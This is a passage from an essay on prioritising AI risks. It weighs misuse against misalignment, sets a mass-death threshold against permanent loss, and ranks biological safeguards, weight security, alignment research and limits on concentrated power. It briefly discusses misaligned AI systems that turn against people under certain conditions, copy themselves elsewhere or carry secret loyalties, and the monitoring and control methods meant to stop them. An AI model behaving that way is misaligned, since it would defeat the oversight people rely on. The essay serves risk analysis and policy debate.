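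In the worked example, the 50% figure applies only to misalignment disasters that kill a million people, so containable failures lower it only if they are that serious. If four out of five of these disasters were containable, the chance of permanent loss from misalignment would fall from 1.5% to 0.6%. That is still six times the original figure for small groups, but only 1.5 times the figure that includes war, weakened institutions and rushed deployment.

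The playbook also separates misalignment from what it calls pure malfunctions, where a system fails for some other reason. Even perfect alignment research wouldn't prevent these, so the playbook recommends controlling how people use AI systems and what the systems are allowed to do. For example, a system without access to a power grid can't shut the grid down, whatever its aims.

### Should anyone rank them?

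Some researchers think this is a false choice. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own. Its behaviour may then look much the same as if it had chosen the aim itself.

Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. Developers need to monitor both users and AI systems, and can use much of the same equipment for both. Detecting a system that will turn against people under certain conditions resembles detecting one that someone has secretly programmed to do so. Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave is much like stopping a person from sending that message.

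Ngo would replace the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know who is in charge, and often won't need to. Ngo thinks it matters more whether the coalition is small, like a terrorist group, or large, like a state. A government worried about terrorists might restrict the open release of AI models. But if it feared a hostile state's biological weapons, it might favor open release, because the hostile state would have advanced AI anyway and open models could help everyone else defend themselves.

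David Krueger criticised a similar distinction in an older post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. Chin takes a more practical approach, describing each risk along seven dimensions and listing measures that suit each one. The measures for intentional harm include checking customers' identities and strengthening security, while those for unintentional harm include investigating failures and making developers more accountable.

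Monitoring helps against both misuse and misalignment, but it is only part of the work on either, so a laboratory with one open post must still choose between a virologist and a researcher who studies deception in AI. Ngo's distinction between small and large actors is probably more useful than the one between misuse and misalignment for someone who cares about permanence, because a terrorist group would have much more difficulty than a state in keeping control of the world.

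### Four measures under each line

Someone who accepts the main points of the argument, but also counts seizures of power, might rank four common measures like this.

| Measure | Priority if the line is a million deaths | Priority if the line is permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards | Highest | Medium |
| Model-weight security | High | High |
| Alignment research | Medium | High |
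| Limits on concentrated power | Low | High |

Raising the line lowers the priority of biological safeguards the most. These include vaccines, early detection of new diseases, screening of DNA orders, and software that stops AI from helping with weapons. Some are cheap for what they might prevent. Amodei writes that Anthropic's software for blocking such help accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He also cites a study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, American rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every supplier. Kapoor and Narayanan also support better screening, since it helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

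These safeguards still have some value at the upper line, because they could prevent the wars and emergency powers that might follow an attack. Screening would also hinder a misaligned AI system that tried to order DNA.

**Model-weight security** matters under both lines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* recommends state-of-the-art information security, partly because malicious actors could steal AI systems. Stopping terrorists from stealing weights may help only briefly, since Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Stopping a dictatorship from stealing a decisive lead could matter for much longer. Good security might also keep a misaligned system from copying itself elsewhere, but it can't stop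 a developer or government that already has the weights from abusing them.

Publishing weights is harder to reverse than any other way of releasing a model. Ben_N therefore suggests stricter tests before open release than before a company offers access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and cut users off. He recognises that open models could spread power more widely, but doubts they would if only a few organisations could afford the computing power to run them at scale.

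Raising the line gives alignment research higher priority, but this research can make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a would-be dictator needs AI that reliably follows orders, so better alignment could remove one obstacle to a permanent dictatorship. Suppose alignment research cuts the 1.5% chance of permanent loss from misalignment by a third, but raises the 2% chance of a permanent seizure of power by a fifth. It then removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.4, for a net reduction of only 0.1 points.

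They do not conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment. They think some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse. They recommend combining alignment with good governance, models that resist manipulation by users, and control methods that limit the damage a misaligned system can do. Research that teaches a model to refuse an illegal order from its own developer would be worth more at the upper line than research that only makes it obedient.

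**Limits on concentrated power** gain the most priority if the line is drawn at permanent loss instead of a million deaths. A bloodless coup would not count under a death threshold, but it could be one of the likeliest ways to cause permanent loss. Useful limits might include testing AI systems for secret loyalties and preventing any one official from commanding an automated army. The field is also small. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many of the other risks from AI. An extra person might therefore achieve more in a neglected area, if there is useful work to do.

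Efforts to prevent misuse can conflict with efforts to limit concentrations of power. Ben_N describes how the US government used export-control powers in 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, after concerns that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it restricted access for everyone. If officials and AI companies keep using the strongest models while everyone else loses access, the restrictions may stop some attacks but leave a few organisations with a large advantage. That advantage would hardly count as a harm if the line is drawn at a million deaths, but it could outweigh the benefit of preventing those attacks if the line is drawn at permanent loss. For this reason, Ben_N would start with controls on DNA and laboratory equipment and restrict access to models only as a last resort.
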